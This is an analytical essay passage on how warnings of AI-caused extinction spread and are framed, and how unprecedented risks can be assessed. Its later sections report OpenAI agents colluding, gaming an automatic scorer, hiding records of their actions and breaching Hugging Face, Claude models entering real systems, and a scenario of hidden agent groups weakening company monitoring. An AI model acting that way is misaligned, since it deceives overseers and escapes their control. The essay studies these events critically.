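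Forlini also called Coxon's post vague, but she asked for screenshots, emails, projects that somebody could shut down, leaders who should resign, and new laws. Even a flawless account of how a virus could kill everyone would not have satisfied her. Her complaint is fair in one respect, since Coxon accused two companies of acting irresponsibly and an accusation needs evidence. However, proof that managers ignored safety warnings would show only that they were careless, not that their products can kill everyone.

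Headline writers who cannot check the extinction claim can attribute it to someone, as Scripps did with "some researchers", or phrase it as a question, as CBS News did with *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* Both approaches are honest, but neither helps readers who do not know whether to trust the researchers.

### Why this warning spread

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Coxon's post as at least the fifth prominent warning from inside the leading companies since 2023. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a post that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about 1 million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 150 million views in about the same time. The same user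 can view a post several times, but the difference is too large for repeat views to explain.

Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument. When Hinton resigned, data centres were not yet a political issue. Polls show that Americans turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who were already angry with AI companies about electricity bills may have been more willing to share an accusation against them. Forlini adds that the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face that summer gave people a tangible example of AI going wrong.

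A letter from two months earlier suggests that these conditions were not enough. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Their letter caused far less alarm, even though opinion on data centres had already turned, OpenAI's models had already escaped from their test environment, and many signatories were far more senior than Coxon.

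The wording may have made the difference. The July letter was a request for policy tools, and Leike's best-known complaint was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, gave a date, and named two companies. Then a senior employee of one of them said Coxon was right. Hinton had spoken about catastrophe in 2023, but to an audience mostly amazed by ChatGPT. Perhaps a blunt warning and a resentful public were both necessary. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because there are only a handful of cases and they differ in many ways.

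Some critics think the post's spread was planned. According to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), the researcher Parker Thayer found that people who already feared extinction had shared the post in its first minutes. He pointed out that some of them belong to the same funding networks as the AI companies, and called the post the start of a public relations operation to help Democrats regulate AI. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, agreed that somebody had made preparations for a "psy op".

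Worried people sharing the post early is weak evidence of a plan, because one would expect them to share such a post first even if nobody had organised them. Coxon also told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest. That counts against the idea that he wanted to raise the company's value, but not against the idea that others used him.

### Availability cascades

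A belief can also spread without anyone planning it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this process as an "availability cascade", a term Lichtenberg applies to Coxon's post. It starts when somebody says something striking in public. People who keep hearing the claim can recall it easily, and they tend to judge what they recall easily to be more likely, much like the students who imagined an election result. Some of them repeat it, and journalists who notice the discussion write stories about it. More people then hear the claim and it seems even more plausible, even if nobody has added any evidence.

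Fear of embarrassment can strengthen the process. A person who privately worried about extinction but didn't want to look silly can admit it once others have. As the belief becomes popular, people who doubt it have more reason to keep quiet, so agreement looks more widespread than it is.

In a related model, the information cascade, a crowd can go wrong even if all its members reason sensibly. Suppose a thousand people announce, one after another, whether they believe a warning that is as likely to be true as false. Each has studied it privately, has a 70% chance of judging it correctly, and relies on their own judgement if the rest of the evidence is balanced.

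The first two people say they believe the warning. The third has privately concluded that it is false, but two judgements outweigh one, so she says she believes it too. The fourth learns nothing from her, because she would have said the same thing whatever she had concluded. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position she was in. All one thousand people end up saying they believe the warning on the basis of the first two people's judgements.

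If the first two people disagree, their judgements cancel out and the next two start again. Both people in a pair are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so the crowd ends up wrong in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%. If the same thousand people had voted in secret, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

People on social media can also read the arguments, and they see dissent as well as agreement, so the effect is weaker there than in the model. But the model still explains why a very large number of people may share a post while exercising very little independent judgement.

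A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. By Bayes' rule, the number of views should change someone's estimate only if true warnings are more likely than false ones to reach that number. There is little reason to think they are here, because Sharma's warning in February got less than a hundredth of the views that Coxon's did, and the danger from AI had not grown a hundredfold by September. Sceptics can't use the cascade as evidence either, because the way a claim spread doesn't make it false.

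Hubinger's reply deserves more weight than a million views, since he works on the problem and was not simply copying Coxon. It strongly supports Coxon's claim that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because colleagues at one company share much of their information and many of their assumptions.

### Five ways to frame the claim

A frame is a choice about which parts of a subject to emphasise, and so about what kind of story to tell. Five frames recur in coverage of extinction from AI, and each leads the audience to judge something different.

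| Frame | Example | What the audience has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alarm | Hubinger and Hinton say 10% | Whether the experts know what they are talking about |
| Science fiction | A security researcher calls the scenarios "sci-fi" | Whether the story sounds absurd |
| Company hype | Musk sees a "psy op" | Who gains from the warning |
| Distraction | *Nature* tells people to stop talking about doomsday | Which harms come first |
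| Political conflict | Trump says "hoax" | Whose side to take |

Only expert alarm and science fiction are relevant to whether extinction is likely, and only indirectly. Axios compared Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety saying, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison shows why the number shocked people outside the industry. But airlines have decades of accident records, while Hubinger's number is a personal judgement about something that has never happened.

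Reporters can also make an expert's claim more alarming than it was. In *VET*, Morris (2026) argues that this happened with the 2023 extinction statement. Some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, yet headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near. The statement gave no date or probability, so readers could not correct that impression.

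The security researcher in the table is Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, who told the Associated Press that the scenarios appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and help AI companies recruit. He also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he has encountered the arguments. Even so, the scenarios may resemble films only because screenwriters thought of them first, so his label is a poor test of whether they could happen.

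Many people read Hubinger's post as company hype. It came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. In *Behind the Curtain*, Axios argues that AI companies now sound suspicious whatever they say. If they say that AI will transform people's lives, many people think of their own experience, in which it is a better search engine. If they say it could become far more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it. But part of the gap between the companies' view of AI and the public's has a real basis, because company staff work with models weeks or months before anyone else sees them.

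The distraction frame was prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* article published a week later. The article called the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought it sounded more like a religion than research.

Political conflict became prominent in September 2026, when Trump described the warnings in what Basu calls "partisan grammar". His adviser David Sacks had already spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. A voter who sees the subject as partisan can decide by party loyalty, without thinking about AI. This view was not fully established by mid-September, since Cruz was alarmed and most Trump voters told Public First's pollsters they saw at least a moderate risk.

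### What counts of news coverage show

Any of these examples could be unusual, so researchers also use content analysis, sorting a large number of articles by fixed rules and counting the results. Extinction played a small part in the older coverage. Chuan and colleagues studied five major American newspapers from 2008 to 2019 and found more coverage of AI's benefits than of its risks. The five risks they found most often were misuse, ethical problems, job losses, loss of privacy and the technology's own shortcomings. However, Fast and Horvitz found growing concern about losing control of AI over three decades of *New York Times* articles, as *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) recounts.

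After ChatGPT appeared, coverage became more extreme in some places. Roe and Perkins examined 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found that they often swung between great promise and impending danger. Xian and colleagues studied American and international news about generative AI and found that most articles were neutral or positive, especially in business reporting. These results need not conflict, because headlines are usually more dramatic than their articles and British newspapers may differ from other outlets.

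News coverage of AI differs between regions and countries. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares AI news across world regions and finds that North American stories emphasise caution more strongly than innovation or collaboration. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) measured what share of each country's articles mentioned each type of risk. The shares differed between countries by more than chance would explain for every type except privacy and security. People in different countries may therefore disagree about AI partly because they have read about different dangers.

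The existential risk category in these counts usually covers more than extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), it includes the end of the human race, but also misaligned AI, war and cyber conflict that follow from a loss of control. A count of articles in that category would overstate how often journalists write about extinction.

Researchers also sort the coverage into different categories. One study in the review lists four narratives: existential risk, rapid acceleration, immediate social risks, and a balance of risks. Morris uses Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. By "Hype" Morris means promises of a wonderful future, while Anthropic's critics used the word to mean that fear was the advertising. An article accusing Anthropic of selling fear might count as Denial for Morris and fit none of the other study's four narratives.

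### Headlines about extinction and headlines about present harms

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction predict that people who read about it will care less about the harms AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. The participants were in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*.

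Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms, even after reading about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. It also shows that a headline can raise concern about catastrophe without explaining how the catastrophe would happen.

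The experiments could not test how talk of extinction affects institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open whether such talk affects what regulators attend to, which research gets funded and whose expertise counts. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can overshadow well-documented harms. A person answering a survey can be very concerned about every risk at once, but an editor has limited space on the front page. Researchers could count news stories and parliamentary questions about, say, biased hiring software in the weeks before and after September 8, 2026, to see whether the numbers fell.

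### Articles about AI's risks or benefits

A full article may affect people more than a headline. In an experiment in May 2024, one group of Americans read only a short definition of AI. Two other groups read the definition and an invented news article of just over 400 words about AI in jobs, health care, public safety and education. One group's version stressed AI's possible benefits in these areas, and the other group's stressed the risks. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

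The risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on daily life by 0.80 points, about twice as much as the benefit article raised them (0.40 points). It also reduced support for developing AI further and increased support for federal regulation. Its readers became less confident that science solves problems without creating new ones, and more inclined to agree that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI. The benefit article made people more favourable to AI but did not reduce their support for regulation.

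The comparison with the group that read no article is not entirely fair. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but had no similar rule for the group without an article. This left 1,330 people in that group, 877 who read about risks and 829 who read about benefits, so the remaining careless participants may be mainly in the group that read nothing. The researchers applied the same rule to both article groups, so the 1.2-point gap between them in expectations of AI's impact is more trustworthy.

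The article about risks dealt with familiar harms, not extinction. In an earlier experiment, Bingaman and colleagues gave some participants a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not. The sentence may have had less effect than the article because it was so short, or because the end of humanity means less to people than their jobs and their children's schools. Telling these explanations apart would require testing an article about extinction as long as the one about familiar harms.

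## What counts as evidence for a catastrophe that has never happened

Even a long article about extinction from AI cannot give readers past cases to compare the warning with, because there are none. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of earlier crashes, but there is no record of a civilisation being destroyed by a superintelligence it built. If that happened on Earth, nobody would be left to record it.

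Scientists have already had to judge whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air, whether an asteroid could wipe people out, whether smoke from a nuclear war could freeze the survivors, and whether a particle collider could destroy the planet. None of these catastrophes had ever happened, so in each case scientists found other evidence to study.

### Four earlier dangers

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was helping to design the atomic bomb, wondered whether its heat might start nuclear reactions in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this was almost impossible, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. A year later Teller and two others argued in more detail that the fire could not spread, because hot nitrogen would radiate energy away faster than the reactions released it. They still thought more work was justified,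 because the argument was complicated and had little experimental basis. Hundreds of explosions in the open air have since supported their conclusion.

Scientists have far more evidence about the risk of extinction from asteroids than from AI. They can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, as the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Data from nuclear tests help researchers work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. A crater in Mexico remains from the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers can search for the next large asteroid with telescopes, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

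Nuclear winter has been harder to settle. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to bring freezing temperatures in summer. More detailed models soon gave milder results. In 1991 Sagan feared that burning oil wells in Kuwait might cool much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low and the effect was mostly regional. Newer climate models again produce years of severe cooling if enough soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Researchers agree that smoke blocks sunlight but still dispute how much would get that high. The answer depends partly on which cities burn, which physics can't determine.

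The fears about colliders concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three: a black hole that swallows the Earth, a clump of "strange matter" that converts the Earth into more of itself, and a change in empty space that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything. Physicists answered mainly by pointing to cosmic rays. These particles from space have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach, and they have not destroyed the Earth or the Moon.

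| Danger | Mechanism | Model | Physical trace | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the air | Nuclear reactions in nitrogen | Energy released compared with energy lost | None before the first test | Calculation, then hundreds of explosions |
| Asteroid impact | Collision, then dust that blocks sunlight | Frequency of impacts by size | Craters | Counting and tracking, which show a small but real risk |
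| Nuclear winter | Smoke that blocks sunlight | Climate models | Cooling after large volcanic eruptions | Still in dispute |
| LHC | Three processes that may not exist | Particle physics and astronomy | Moon and stars that have survived cosmic rays | Several separate arguments, then years of operation |
| Extinction from AI | A very capable system with unintended aims | None that experts generally accept | Misbehaviour by today's systems | Still in dispute |

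People can describe a mechanism by which AI might cause extinction, but only in words. Nobody has an equation that connects an AI's abilities to the number of people it would kill, like the one astronomers use to connect an asteroid's size to its energy. Of the four cases, nuclear winter is the most similar, because its result also depends on what people decide to do. A further difficulty with AI is that a capable system might respond to attempts to stop it, which an asteroid can't do.

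Researchers have one advantage in being able to test AI systems before anyone builds a superintelligence, but they can test only the systems that exist. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but that this figure would describe today's technology instead of the future technology people fear.

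### What survivors can observe

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument from cosmic rays that physicists had missed for years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a universe had a million planets with intelligent life, and natural disasters of the feared kind were so common that only a thousand of the planets escaped, people on those thousand would still find everything intact. People in a universe where such disasters never happen would find the same thing, so neither group could work out from their planet's survival which universe they live in. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises here because only survivors can collect the evidence.

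Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with a fact that the filter does not affect: the Earth formed fairly late. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. By then, according to Ord and colleagues, RHIC had operated for five years without anyone noticing the gap in its safety argument.

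Survival may still be evidence in some cases. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. He can observe this only because he is alive, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, people were alive before the first bomb test and could have predicted either result, so their survival of hundreds of tests seems to be some evidence about the risk. Philosophers disagree about when this reasoning works.

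We can only observe a history in which humanity survived, but with AI this bias is a smaller problem than the lack of any test of superintelligence. People have survived seventy years of computers, none of which was superintelligent. Smaller disasters are more useful evidence because they leave witnesses. If AI can cause catastrophes through misuse or accident, we would expect many minor ones for every major one, as with asteroid impacts, so a long period without minor disasters would be reassuring. It would be less reassuring about an AI that deliberately behaved well until it was strong enough to overpower people, since such an AI might cause no minor disasters.

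### When the argument may be wrong

Even an excellent safety argument can contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues express this with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

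Experts may be wrong more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A mistake can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody knew that radioactivity heats it from within. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test in the Pacific to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because two teams' software used different units.

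The strange-matter analysis for RHIC put the risk below two in a billion per year but relied on about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example, in which a physicist speaking about the LHC mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to justify.

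It is safer to rely on several arguments that don't share weak points than on a single argument. A 2008 study of possible black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, which would make cosmic rays a good test of whether they are dangerous. If they lost the charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. The Earth would be in danger only if all three arguments failed.

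One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can completely prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Building a superintelligence is different because there is an argument, good or bad, that building it is more dangerous than not building it.

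The formula also weakens arguments for danger. Suppose a reader finds an argument in a book that extinction from AI is 95% likely. She thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 3% without it. Her estimate should be 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.5, or 49%. If she then reads an argument that the risk is one in a million, and gives that argument a 95% chance of being sound, the same calculation starting from 3% puts her estimate at about 0.15%, which is 1,500 times the figure in the argument. The formula pulls both extremes toward her starting estimate of 3%, which she has to reach by some other method.

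This correction matters most for people who are very sure that AI will or won't cause extinction. Suppose a doubter would also put the risk at 3% if her reasoning turned out to be flawed. She can hold that the overall risk is one in a million only if the chance of a flaw is below about one in thirty thousand. Arguments about AI deserve less confidence than particle physics because they depend on disputed ideas about intelligence and society. However, the correction should not be applied to an estimate that already allows for mistakes, as a careful forecaster's overall judgement should.

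### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they can reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch about extinction is not one. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate and argue that all three fail for AI.

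An inductive estimate comes from past cases, as when an insurer studies similar drivers. The forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of cases similar enough to count. For car crashes, different choices might change the answer by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

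A deductive estimate of risk comes from a trustworthy model. Asteroid researchers have such a model because they study a purely physical system. Some forecasters have tried to predict when AI will match human abilities by estimating how much computation a human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these forecasts much shakier than those about asteroids, and they point out that even a correct date for human-level AI would not help estimate the risk of losing control of it.

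That leaves subjective estimates, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a high estimate among the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low one among the superforecasters. The forecasters' written reasons contained no quantitative models and often resembled the speculation of ordinary people.

A forecaster can greatly overestimate rare dangers and still have an excellent record, so a good record doesn't show whose intuitions about such dangers to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two predict separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better, using a common scoring method.

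This striking result depends on a test made up mostly of ordinary events. A test of rare events would work much faster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the forecaster's estimates were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. Such a test would expose a habit of exaggerating rare dangers, but it would not show that someone who judges dam failures well can also judge AI. The objection about reference classes is therefore the stronger one.

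Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that, as they also claim, restrictions would probably increase the risk. The reader asked why governments should not also choose policies that help if the risk is high. That is a good question, because a rule that tests policies only against a negligible risk favours people who believe the risk is negligible.

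*Big bang, low bar* offers another reply, based on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned NASA of a disaster before the 1986 launch, without large statistical trials to support them. Risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the engineers had damaged seals from earlier flights to examine, so they were extrapolating from a fault in the same machine.

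Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that probabilities for rare and unique events are useful to policymakers. Hickman works at Metaculus, a forecasting website, and so has an interest in the answer. One advantage of a number is that other people can hold a forecaster to it, which they can't do with a statement that the risk is "serious". The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something. That misses their point, which is that probabilities of extinction from AI shouldn't be used to justify laws. They largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events.

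Policymakers can also ask experts for more than a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but recommends additional tools for dealing with uncertainty. A minister could ask, for example, how much informed people disagree and what discovery would most change their estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should use a 5% estimate in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were as reliable as an insurer's figure. But an estimate too rough for that can still be good enough to reject the assumption that the risk is zero.

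### Waiting for better evidence

A government that distrusts the estimates might wait. It would then face the evidence dilemma that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, which is hard to avoid because AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects.

For many products, waiting for evidence of harm before acting works well enough. If a medicine damages some patients' livers, a regulator can count the cases and withdraw it. This approach would fail for extinction because nobody would be left to act on the decisive evidence.

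Investors and academics have called for AI policy "based on evidence". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect dangers that are hard to study. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to assess risks, report incidents and let outsiders examine their systems.

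The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but the comparison has limits. Researchers could count lung cancers and measure carbon dioxide, and the companies disputed or hid the results. With extinction from AI, decisive data may not exist, so people could also ask for more evidence in good faith. Rules that produce evidence are attractive because both sides can support them. They cost fairly little, and their results could weaken the case that AI is dangerous as well as strengthen it.

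They don't settle whether to slow AI development in the meantime. Suppose a pause would have serious drawbacks and a year of research would show whether it was necessary. Waiting for that research before pausing would mean eight million expected deaths if the chance of extinction during the year is one in a thousand, and eight if it is one in a billion. The decision to wait therefore depends on a probability that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate.

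### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provided some evidence about the earlier steps of the argument. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards removed. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the investigations by OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

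METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce answers to the test by cheating, and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This differs from early accounts, in which the agents were after the answers. The agents also tried to disguise the records of their own actions. Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 7% of the transcripts contained small attempts to do this. Some agents risked failing their own task to help the group.

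Experts disagree about whether the agents went rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security professor Alan Woodward says they did not, since they had a task and cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI for dangerous behaviour, thinks the word fits if it means that the agents went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that they had developed malicious goals. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering and says that talk of autonomous machines lets the company escape responsibility.

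Khlaaf's explanation is compatible with the usual worry about misalignment. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack, but it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. Her point is most relevant to whether people can contain such systems. If the failure was elementary, it is weak evidence of how well a careful company would contain them, but it does show that a leading company was not careful enough.

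Cotra is much more alarmed by the incident, which feels to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its work. If governments and armies depended on the company's systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power.

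A reader asked what the mechanism would be, listing nuclear weapons, a biological agent and a robot coup among the options. Another replied that Cotra's six months referred only to the first stage. The first reader's question is the old request for a scenario, but the discussion is further along because people now have real events to start from. Still, "50% of the way" is an intuitive estimate of progress through a process that nobody has seen completed, and the later stages could be far harder than the earlier ones. A takeover also would not have to end in extinction.

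Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to it. A first search of 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious, but this does not give a rate of four in 481 million, because in most of those transcripts the models had no chance to enter a real company's systems.

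| Step in the argument | What the incidents support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable than people | Agents can carry out long and skilled projects together | Whether AI will surpass people at nearly everything |
| Its aims do not match ours | Agents pursued a high score by means their makers did not want | Whether future aims would be lasting or deadly |
| It gains the means to act | Agents obtained access and information that helped with their task | Whether they would seek power on the scale of a country |
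| People cannot stop it | OpenAI failed to notice for about a week | Whether people could stop a system they knew to be dangerous |
| Everyone dies | Nothing | The whole step |

The limits of the break-in are also evidence. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, but found no sign of changes to its public models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had said they would become more worried if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The break-in came closer to meeting that condition than anything before it, but did not meet it.

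### What the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports add

Incidents show what AI systems have done, but AI companies also publish arguments about what their systems are unlikely to do. These arguments are the nearest equivalent to the colliders' safety reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had gone unnoticed. Six months earlier, Anthropic had rated this risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

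These layers of protection are less independent than the three arguments about black holes, though several layers are still better than one. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that its models might have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognised a test could hide both its abilities and its aims, so a mistake about how often models recognise tests could weaken several claims at once.

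In October, METR's staff examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had a right to veto the review's contents but did not use it to remove anything.

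This supports doubters, since it is expert evidence that the models of July 2026 were not about to kill everyone. It also supports worriers, because the reassurance will stop applying as the models improve, unless something better replaces it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Neither review examined how an AI could kill the last survivors.

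Outsiders have little chance to check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Two outsiders could find the flaw in the argument for RHIC's safety because physicists had published it, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check evidence that remains secret.
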